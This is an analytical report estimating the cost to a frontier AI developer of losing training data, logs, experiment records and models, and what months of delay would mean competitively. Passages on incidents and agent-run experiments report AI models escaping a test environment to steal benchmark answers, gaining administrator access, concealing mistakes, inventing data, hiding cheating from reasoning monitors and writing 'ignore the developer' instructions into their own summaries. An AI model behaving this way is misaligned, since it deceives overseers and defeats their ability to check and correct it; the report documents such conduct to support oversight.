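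A developer is less certain to be able to get another copy of custom work from its supplier. Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as others, according to Barber and Denain, and a customer that pays this much may insist that the supplier delete its copy after delivery. The terms of such contracts are rarely public. Many developers also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret, and suppliers would have no copies of these environments.

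A breach at Mercor in early 2026 gives some indirect evidence that suppliers hold sensitive material. Attackers got in through a malicious version of a widely used software library. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed AI companies' training methods, that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating, and that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor. Meta had not resumed that work by late July. A breach like this gives customers good reason to ask suppliers to keep less material, which would leave fewer copies to recover after a wipe.

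### Whether AI could do the labelling

An AI model can also compare answers, and it is far cheaper than a person. In the version of this method that Anthropic calls Constitutional AI, the model judges answers against a written list of principles. Suppose that each of the 3 million comparisons uses 2,000 tokens, at Mechanize's price of $15 per million:

3 million × 2,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $90,000

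AI comparisons would cost less than 1% of the $16 million for human ones and could be finished in days. The principles the AI uses to judge are short enough to print. If AI judgements were as good as human ones, losing the human comparisons would hardly matter.

In Meta's 2023 tests, its reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 63.2% of a test set of Meta's own comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. It often got close calls wrong. GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, agreed with annotators on 58.6%, and two reward models built by others agreed on about 53%. A general AI judge was therefore a better substitute than somebody else's reward model, but worse than a model trained on the developer's own comparisons. Models have improved so much since then that the gap may have closed.

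Expert tasks are harder to replace this way. Automatic graders, including AI judges, are now normal in reinforcement learning, but somebody has to decide what the grader should reward. *The Training Grounds* (2026) mentions a system called AutoEnv in which AI coding agents write new environments at an average cost of about $4. That is thousands of times cheaper than a $20,000 website replica, but it doesn't show that the environments would improve a frontier model. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many website replicas written hastily with AI are too buggy to be useful.

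Developers' purchases are probably better evidence. They had very capable AI judges in the first half of 2026 and still paid Mercor more than half a billion dollars. They probably would not have done so if AI feedback could replace all of that work. But suppliers that once sold mostly human labels now sell environments as well, which suggests that people are spending less time choosing between two answers and more time writing tasks and grading guides. After a wipe, a developer could probably have AI redo most of its ordinary comparisons, with people checking a sample, but should expect to pay experts again for difficult tasks.

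The developer would also need a model to do the judging. It could start at once if its own had survived, but otherwise it would have to use an open-weight model or rent a competitor's, and its new model might pick up that judge's preferences. Before any loss, the developer could test how well AI comparisons replace human ones by post-training two copies of the same base model, one with the original human comparisons and one with AI replacements, and having people judge the results without knowing which was which.

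### What nobody can collect again

Comparisons become less useful as models change. A reward model trained on one version's answers can quickly become less accurate when a newer version writes differently, so Meta collected new comparisons before each new round of training. A developer that lost its comparisons for a model from two years ago would seldom want to buy them again, even if it still had the model.

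The old answers can stay useful for longer than the judgements. Meta trained the third version of Llama 2's chat model only on answers from the second, and it became worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all the earlier versions. A developer that had lost both the answers and the models that wrote them could not do the same, though a modern model could probably write better poems.

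Users' past conversations are the clearest example of data that would be lost permanently. Some will have shown rare failures that testers had not thought of. Losing these conversations would matter less if staff had turned each important failure into a test and saved it somewhere safe. A developer with no model left to serve would also get no new feedback until it found a substitute model.

Collection can also stop for reasons unrelated to a wipe. Meta paused its employee-tracking programme in June 2026 after leaving sensitive data exposed. If it had lost its recordings during the pause, it could not have started replacing them until the programme resumed, and staff who knew about the exposure might have been less willing to take part.

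## What would be lost with training logs and experiment records

Frontier developers spend most of their research compute on finding out what works. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' total spending on research compute went to the final training runs, including post-training, for the models they released. They assumed that a company pays for a model about three months before releasing it.

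| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

"Everything else" covers experiments of all sizes, synthetic data and models the companies never released. None of the three companies has published a breakdown.

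The percentages are rough. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their totals when they went public, but OpenAI's total comes from press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, before the year ended. According to Epoch AI, the documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. If the true period was three years, OpenAI's total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs 8%.

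The cost of the final runs is even less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, gives:

40,000 × 90 × 24 × $1.50 ≈ $130 million

100,000 × 165 × 24 × $3 ≈ $1.2 billion

Neither extreme is likely, and even the higher one is less than a quarter of $5 billion. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. The OpenAI figures are also old. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 and that about half of it went to research, a smaller share than in 2024.

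Denain and Wu studied how cheaply competitors can catch up, and did not consider the destruction of records. By inference, though, a developer that kept its knowledge would avoid most of the spending in the "everything else" column, while one that lost its knowledge would have to repeat some of that spending.

Companies that know roughly what the leading developers do still seem to need many experiments. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, although ideas reach them through publications and researchers who change jobs. Some of those experiments presumably test the companies' own ideas, so this is only modest evidence that detailed knowledge of the leaders' methods is worth a lot.

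### What the records contain

The best-known public example is the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Meta released it in 2022. According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, the company published all its notes so that other researchers could build on the work more easily. The notes also show how much compute and human effort the training took.

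The engineers on call wrote the 114-page logbook during the run. Hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. When training became unstable, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. At one point they replaced the Adam algorithm with a simpler one, saw no benefit and switched back. Someone who had only the final configuration file would see that the run used Adam, but not that the engineers had tried the simpler algorithm, and might well try it again.

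The logbook is also useful for planning. At the speed Meta reported, the run needed about 33 days of computing. *OPT-175B*, a page of technical notes, gives two figures for the run's actual length, 56 days and 63, so the chips were doing useful work only 52% to 59% of the time. The writer had not searched the logbook for the reason the two figures differ by a week, but it is probably there. A team that planned a rerun from the code alone might have expected to finish in about half the time the run actually took.

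Ai2 released a fuller public record for Olmo 3, including the data, code and snapshots. Outsiders can learn from other people's mistakes by reading a logbook like Meta's, but they also need those other materials to repeat the work.

A frontier developer's records probably include everything in this table.

| Record | Where else it may survive | What the team would do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Code and configuration files | Test the important ones again |
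| Loss curves (the model's error at each step) | Charts in papers and presentations | Judge a rerun with nothing to compare it to |
| Failed attempts | Staff's memories | Risk repeating them |
| Fitted scaling laws | Planning documents | Repeat a series of small runs |
| Evaluation baselines | Published scores of released models | Test the old models again, if they survive |
| Data order | The program that shuffled the data, if its settings survive | Use a new order, and lose the ability to trace a problem to a batch |
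| Reasons for decisions | Messages and memories | Reopen settled questions |

Most training logs and experiment records take up little storage. If a program records 100 numbers at each of a million steps, at 8 bytes each, the file is 0.8 GB. Ten thousand experiments of that size would take up 8 TB, which fits on one hard drive. Like the feedback data, though, the records are scattered, with measurements in a tracking service, plans in shared documents and reasons in chat messages.

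### Repeating a scaling study

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts how well a large model will perform. Developers use it to decide how big a model to train and on how much data. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a typical study, in which Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters using 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations per run.

Within one budget, a larger model has to train on less text, because the number of operations is about 6 × parameters × tokens. If the model is too small, it can't make good use of all the text. If it is too large, it sees too little. Somewhere in between is the best size, and Meta found it for each budget. It then fitted a formula linking the budget, C, to the best number of tokens:

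tokens = a × Cᵇ

If a wipe destroyed the results, the team would have to train the small models again. Suppose there were ten budgets, adding up to 1.5 × 10²² operations, and eight models at each:

8 × 1.5 × 10²² = 1.2 × 10²³ operations

1.2 × 10²³ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 96,000 chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, the whole study would cost about $190,000, or $450,000 if utilisation is only 15%. At the higher utilisation, 1,024 chips could finish it in four days. It would use about 0.3% as many operations as Llama 3's final run, which used 3.8 × 10²⁵. At the same proportion, a study for the illustrative $800 million run would cost about $2.5 million.

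Losing one scaling law is a nuisance, but remembering it roughly could be worse than repeating the study. The text of Meta's report rounds the law's constants, a and b, to 0.29 and 0.53. With those values, the formula gives 10.5 trillion training tokens for Llama 3's compute budget, whereas Meta's extrapolation was 16.55 trillion tokens and a model of 402 billion parameters. Anyone who used the rounded values would have trained a model of about 605 billion parameters. It might have been almost as good, since quality changes slowly near the best size, but it would have cost about 50% more to run for every customer.

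A developer also has many such studies, because each one applies to a particular architecture and mix of data. If each costs 0.3% as much as the final run, repeating a hundred would cost roughly a third as much as that run, or about $250 million for the $800 million example. That is close to an upper limit, because a team that remembered which design had worked best would need to repeat only the studies for that design.

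### What code and memory would preserve

If the code survives, it will preserve most of the successful settings, and staff will probably remember the main findings behind their model. They will remember failed experiments much less reliably. A failed experiment usually leaves nothing in the code, and the person who ran it may have moved to a competitor. Staff will also forget exact comparisons, including whether the gap between two methods was larger than the usual difference between two runs with identical settings.

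Many of the lost results would already be out of date. An experiment on an architecture the company has abandoned has little value, and a method that failed on a small model two years ago may work on a large one now. A team that had forgotten the failure might try the method again and benefit, but only by luck, and it would also repeat many attempts that still don't work.

A rough estimate of the cost has three parts:

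cost = spending on experiments × share still useful × share that neither code nor memory preserves

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on research compute in 2025 at $4.1 billion, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of that went to final training runs. If the share was between OpenAI's 10% and MiniMax's 23%, Anthropic spent about $3.2 billion to $3.7 billion on other research compute. The table starts from $3.5 billion, and all its percentages are invented.

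| Situation | Share still useful | Share lost | Cost of repeating the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code survives and nearly all the staff are still there | 20% | 10% | $70 million |
| The code survives but many experimenters have left | 30% | 30% | $315 million |
| The code is gone too | 50% | 60% | $1.05 billion |

The answer varies fifteenfold because nobody has measured the last two inputs. A developer could measure one of them in a few days. It could pick fifty experiments from a year ago at random, ask the people responsible to write down from memory the settings, the result and the reason for the next decision, and compare their answers with the logs.

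### Checking a rerun

The team would also miss its old loss curves. With the curve from the first run, staff can check within a day or two whether a rerun is learning as fast as it should. Without it, a mistake in the data or settings might look like normal progress for much longer. The illustrative 200,000-chip cluster costs $9.6 million a day, so noticing a serious mistake ten days late would waste $96 million, and a single loss curve could therefore be worth more than dozens of scaling studies.

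Even with perfect logs, retraining would not reproduce identical weights, for the reasons given earlier. But the team could see where the new run diverged from the original and judge whether the difference mattered.

### Investigating incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI models under evaluation escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, then called for independent investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, access to the training data and the ability to run the models involved. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes. Of all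 these, only the interviews would still be possible after a complete wipe.

Training records matter because the cause of an incident may lie months before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found evidence that its training may have inadvertently contributed to the breach. To test this, investigators need records of what the model did during training and which behaviour earned a reward.

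An earlier case shows how comparisons between experiments can help. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and made it excessively flattering. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's explanation that several changes had looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem together. OpenAI mentioned changes to how it used feedback, memory and fresher data. Three changes can be on or off in eight combinations:

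2 × 2 × 2 = 8

If the logs hold results for the original model and for each change alone, investigators need to train only the other four of the eight models. Without the logs, they have to train all eight, or as many as they can still reproduce. OpenAI has not said that it investigated this way, but the same reasoning applies to any problem caused by a combination of changes.

Developers may also need records from long before they notice a problem. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the earliest incident took place in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, describes all six as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. If both accounts are exact, OpenAI took more than four months to notice at least one incident, and it could study it only because the records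 still existed.

OpenAI now aims to publish an incident within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases can take longer. Without logs, a company would probably have to treat many simple cases as complex.

### Evidence for safety claims

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses "safety case" to mean a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already rely on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, extends the idea to development and proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases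 by November, along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

These rules would make a loss of records more disruptive. If a wipe destroyed a run's safety documentation but left its checkpoints, the developer could technically resume the run at once. Under OpenAI's proposal, however, it would first have to rebuild the documentation.

Without training logs and experiment records, staff could still repeat tests of a model's behaviour as long as they had the weights, but they couldn't recover the history of its training. Ezell and colleagues describe research in which developers penalised a model for thinking about cheating, and the model learned to hide what it was doing. A company that monitors its models by reading their written reasoning would therefore want to show that it never trained them this way. It would need its training records to do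 so, because the weights alone aren't enough evidence.

The missing evidence might not stop a release, because a company might decide that new tests were enough. OpenAI describes safety cases as a goal and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Regulators could be less flexible. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under California's frontier AI law or the systemic-risk rules of the EU AI Act, so the company's internal practices are now tied to legal duties. Reporting to outsiders can help because they may have copies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR extensive non-public information for a report in May 2026, and METR may still have some of it, unless the companies required METR to delete it.

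### When AI agents run the experiments

The case for relying on memory depends largely on a person having run the experiment, which is becoming less common. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that coding-agent spending by OpenAI researchers was doubling roughly every month. Spending is an imperfect measure of how many experiments agents run, but growth that fast suggests they are taking on much more of the work.

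If an agent tries forty variants overnight and reports only the best one, the researcher learns about one result. The agent normally starts its next task with only the text it is given, so it won't remember the other thirty-nine unless it has saved them somewhere. If those records were wiped, neither the researcher nor the agent could supply the missing results from memory.

As developers use agents more, experiment records become more important, but also easier to keep and, in some cases, cheaper to replace. Agents leave better records than people do because their commands, results and written reasoning are already text, which a developer can save automatically, whereas engineers often don't write up failures. Agents could also repeat lost experiments quickly if the company still had a capable model and enough chips.

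A bigger worry is that agents' summaries may be inaccurate. Fried and Sabin describe incidents in which models in training tried to conceal mistakes, invent missing historical data and hide mismatches between versions of their sources. OpenAI found that an unreleased model had put instructions to ignore the developer's messages into 27 of its own summaries. A developer that kept only its agents' summaries might rely on invented results and have no way to check them after a wipe.

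It would be safer to save the raw measurements directly from the training program, in a place where the agents can't change them. Axios reports that the agents involved in the Hugging Face breach gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. An agent with that kind of access might be able to alter or delete the record of its own work.

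## What months of delay would cost

A wipe that destroys the models customers use stops sales until the developer restores or replaces them. If it destroys only a model still in training, sales continue but the next release comes later. Stopped sales cost far more per day, but a delayed release is probably more likely, because released models have copies at several suppliers and unreleased ones usually don't.

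### When customers have nothing to use

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 gives an idea of the scale. According to Tully, it was $11.6 billion:

$11.6 billion ÷ 91 days ≈ $127 million a day

An outage of about a week, like the one at the pension fund UniSuper, would cost Anthropic about $890 million in sales.

The lost profit would be smaller, partly because some sales would only be postponed. A business that meant to have Claude check its code on Monday may pay for the same work a week later, and many subscribers will already have paid for the month. The company would also avoid some costs, though not many. Computing is its largest expense, at about $62 million a day that quarter, and it owes much of that money whether or not it can use the chips. Suppose that Anthropic could avoid 30% of it, which is the share of its infrastructure deals, by value, that it can cancel:

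$127 million − (0.3 × $62 million) ≈ $108 million a day

Those deals mostly cover future years, so the share the company could avoid today may be different. The $108 million already includes the rent on idle chips, so adding it again would count it twice. Some of those chips needn't stay idle, since the company could use them to retrain whatever it had lost.

A day's revenue also leaves out the customers who never return. Tully reports that 11,900 businesses each bring Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025, so most of the large customers are recent. They also have alternatives. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. If customers who provide 5% of revenue left and stayed away for a year, the loss would be:

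$11.6 billion × 4 quarters × 0.05 ≈ $2.3 billion

That is more than the $1.8 billion in sales that a complete two-week outage would cost. Nobody has measured how many customers would leave, so this is the least certain part of the estimate.

### When only the next model disappears

If the released models survive, the developer loses only the extra sales the new model would have brought in during the delay, but those could be large. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, though the published figures don't show how much of the rise came from new models. The table uses two assumed increases in revenue from the next model, 10% and 50%.

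| Length of delay | Sales lost if no model is available | Sales lost if the next model would have added 10% | Sales lost if it would have added 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $1.8 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 30 days | $3.8 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 90 days | $11.4 billion | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |

Even at 10%, a 90-day delay would cost more than the illustrative $800 million training run. The last two columns also assume that existing customers stay, which becomes less likely as competitors release better models.

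### OpenAI's two halts in 2026

The closest real-world evidence on the cost of such delays comes from OpenAI, which stopped part of its training twice in 2026 for safety reasons.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first halt on 18 August, after the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It cited the July break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that an unreleased model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

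This halt did not keep Astra from customers for long. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) dates the release to 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. OpenAI said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models.

The second halt covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. It lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, but the company did not announce that it had resumed until 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. During the halt, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was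 worried about unauthorised behaviour. The delay to its release was therefore due to the model's conduct, not to lost training time.

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and 75 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) calls GPT-6 Astra the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI still gave customers two new, cheaper models in the meantime, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

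OpenAI was still among the leaders afterwards. The company said that its new model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). But *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers saw the models get stuck in loops and stop before finishing tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 was also in first place on a broader index on 3 December (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

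Two halts of about two weeks evidently didn't push OpenAI out of the leading group. They may still have been expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures. If the halts had left 100,000 chips idle for 14 days and then for 11, the wasted rent would have been:

25 days × $4.8 million = $120 million

The real figure could be much lower, since OpenAI could use the paused chips for other work. Nobody outside the company can tell what it would have released without the halts.

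#### Why a wipe would take longer

A planned pause leaves every file in place. Staff can save a checkpoint before they stop and resume from the same step, so a two-week pause delays a run by about two weeks. After a wipe, they also have to repeat work:

delay = time to secure and rebuild the systems + time to repeat the lost work

If the first part takes 14 days and the newest isolated copy is 30 days old, the run is 44 days late. With no copy, the illustrative rerun would take about 170 days.

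OpenAI's experience suggests that 14 days is optimistic for the first part. By 18 August, at least 18 days after the Hugging Face incident, the company had restored some code execution under tighter controls, but it was still checking workloads one by one, and a significant number were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI had all its files and could choose what to restart first. A developer recovering from a wipe would have to do similar security work while looking for its missing data, and might not know whether the intruder still had access.

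Stricter security can also slow the work that follows. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitors. If half of a run's computing went to running models, repeating it under such monitoring would take about 10% more computing.

### Three months measured in progress

The faster AI improves, the more a delay costs. METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software. A three-month delay is therefore a little less than one doubling:

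3 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 0.83 doublings

2^0.83 ≈ 1.8

A developer three months behind schedule would have models that could handle tasks only 56% as long as planned. If it had expected to release a model with a 27-hour horizon, about the longest that METR has measured for a public model, it would have one with a horizon of about 15 hours. A two-week delay would shorten the 27-hour horizon by only 2 or 3 hours, while a six-month delay would reduce it to less than 9 hours.

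The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so a three-month delay would equal between 0.76 and 0.93 doublings. The horizons were much less certain, and one kind of error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, which could change the doubling time too.

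Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a person needs to do it. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is a bigger problem for comparisons with old models than for estimates of a delay today, because frontier models' horizons are well past 30 minutes.

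Benchmark horizons may not reflect useful work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons projected from METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. If Naam is right, a three-month delay would set a customer back much less in practice than 0.83 doublings suggests. METR's figure is probably best used as an upper estimate of the delay's effect on everyday work.

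#### Slower research during the recovery

A wipe could also slow a developer's later progress by destroying the models that help with its research. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on a broad capability index have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR thinks AI probably caused much of the acceleration, but has no decisive evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's wider estimate of the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times.

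Suppose that AI accounts for half of the extra speed, and that a developer must manage without it for six months:

1.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 1.45

1.45 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 76% of normal speed

6 months × 24% ≈ 1.4 months lost

If AI accounts for all of the extra speed, the developer loses about 2.8 months. It would probably lose less, because it could rent a competitor's public model or download an open-weight one. This loss is in addition to the time needed to retrain.

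### How far apart the developers are

Three months is a long time compared with the gaps between the leading companies. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores from October on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. The best score in Epoch AI's data from late April was 159.4, for GPT-5.5 Pro, so the top score rose by 9.6 points in the 4.4 months before GPT-6 Astra came out:

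9.6 points ÷ 4.4 months ≈ 2.2 points a month

3 points ÷ 2.2 ≈ 1.4 months

Google was therefore about six weeks of progress behind. The conversion is rough because Epoch AI updates the index and each score has a wide margin of error. At the same pace, a company that shared first place and then made no progress for three months would end up 6.6 points behind, more than twice Google's gap.

Open-weight models matter here because they are the best models a developer's customers could download and run themselves. Raschka counts the days since a closed model first reached the best open model's score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes a similar comparison for hacking and cyber defence. The UK's AI Security Institute does too, in work that Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) describes. An earlier analysis, *How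 far behind are open models?*, compares results on public tests with results on tests whose questions are secret.

| Source | What it covers | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Semafor | Cybersecurity, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
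| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Secret tests | 8 to 10 months |

The gap on secret tests is probably the better guide to real ability, because developers can't have trained on the questions. All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the true lead may be longer.

On the shortest estimate, a three-month delay would leave a leading developer selling a model no better than one anyone can download, and it might have to cut its prices. At Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, a 10% cut would cost about $1.2 billion a quarter even if no customer left. On the longer estimates, the developer's model would still be better than the free ones, though perhaps no better than its rivals' closed models.

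### Whether a lost lead is lost for good

Recent history is evidence against the idea. In Epoch AI's data, the lead among public models changed hands four times in the seven months from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI led in August with GPT-5, Google in November with Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI in December with GPT-5.2, Google in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI in March with GPT-5.4 Pro. Some of those changes could be measurement error, since the plausible ranges for GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlap almost completely.

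Anthropic's recovery is clearer. In August 2025 its Claude Opus 4.1 scored 144.7, behind both GPT-5 at 150.0 and OpenAI's older o3, which had already passed 147. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 on the day OpenAI released a model that scored 155.9, and by October Anthropic shared first place.

Google also fell behind and recovered. It led in February 2026, but Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in early September, scored 157, hardly better than Google's February model. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. That 12-point gap exaggerates how far behind Google was, because Flash models are its smaller, cheaper line. Six weeks later, Gemini 4 Argon brought Google within three points of the lead.

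Each of these companies still had its datasets, checkpoints and experiment records when it caught up, and often had a better model already in training. A developer recovering from a wipe would lack some of these. There is also a selection effect, because a list of leading models leaves out any companies that fell behind and gave up.

The past may be a poor guide if AI soon does most AI research, because Hendrycks and Khoja expect small leads to grow at that point. Mowshowitz argues that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors by themselves, less than a year away, and that METR found no bottleneck to further acceleration. But a faster pace has not yet made the order of the leading companies permanent, since Anthropic and Google both caught up during the period when METR thinks progress had already nearly doubled in speed.

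### What sabotage would have to achieve

To hold back a rival country, sabotage would have to cause a delay longer than that country's lead. At present, wiping one American company's files would probably not do that. Two American companies were tied for first place in October, so the loss of either one's models would have left the best American score unchanged. If both had lost their models, Google would have been only about six weeks of progress behind where they had been.

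To overtake the United States this way, China would have to delay every leading American developer. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the American frontier in December 2026. Delaying all the American leaders by more than about three months could therefore put China ahead, but a two-week delay would not. The delay needed would be shorter if China had better unreleased models, and longer if the American companies did.

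Whether a wipe could cause a three-month delay depends on recovery time, which no developer has published. A company could measure it by restoring from isolated copies and counting the days until it can serve a model again or resume an interrupted training run. OpenAI could also report how much later than planned its paused runs finished. If a two-week halt delayed a run by four weeks, estimates that count only the days of lost work are too low.

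Recovery without any checkpoints is harder to measure, but a developer could test it on a small model. It would give a team clean machines, withhold the original checkpoints and experiment records, and time how long the team took to produce a model that matched the original's scores. At 1% of the cost of the illustrative training run, the test would cost about $8 million in computing. If the original work took 20 days and the repeat took 25, the missing records would be a minor problem. If the repeat took 60 days, a frontier developer in the same position could easily be more than three months late.
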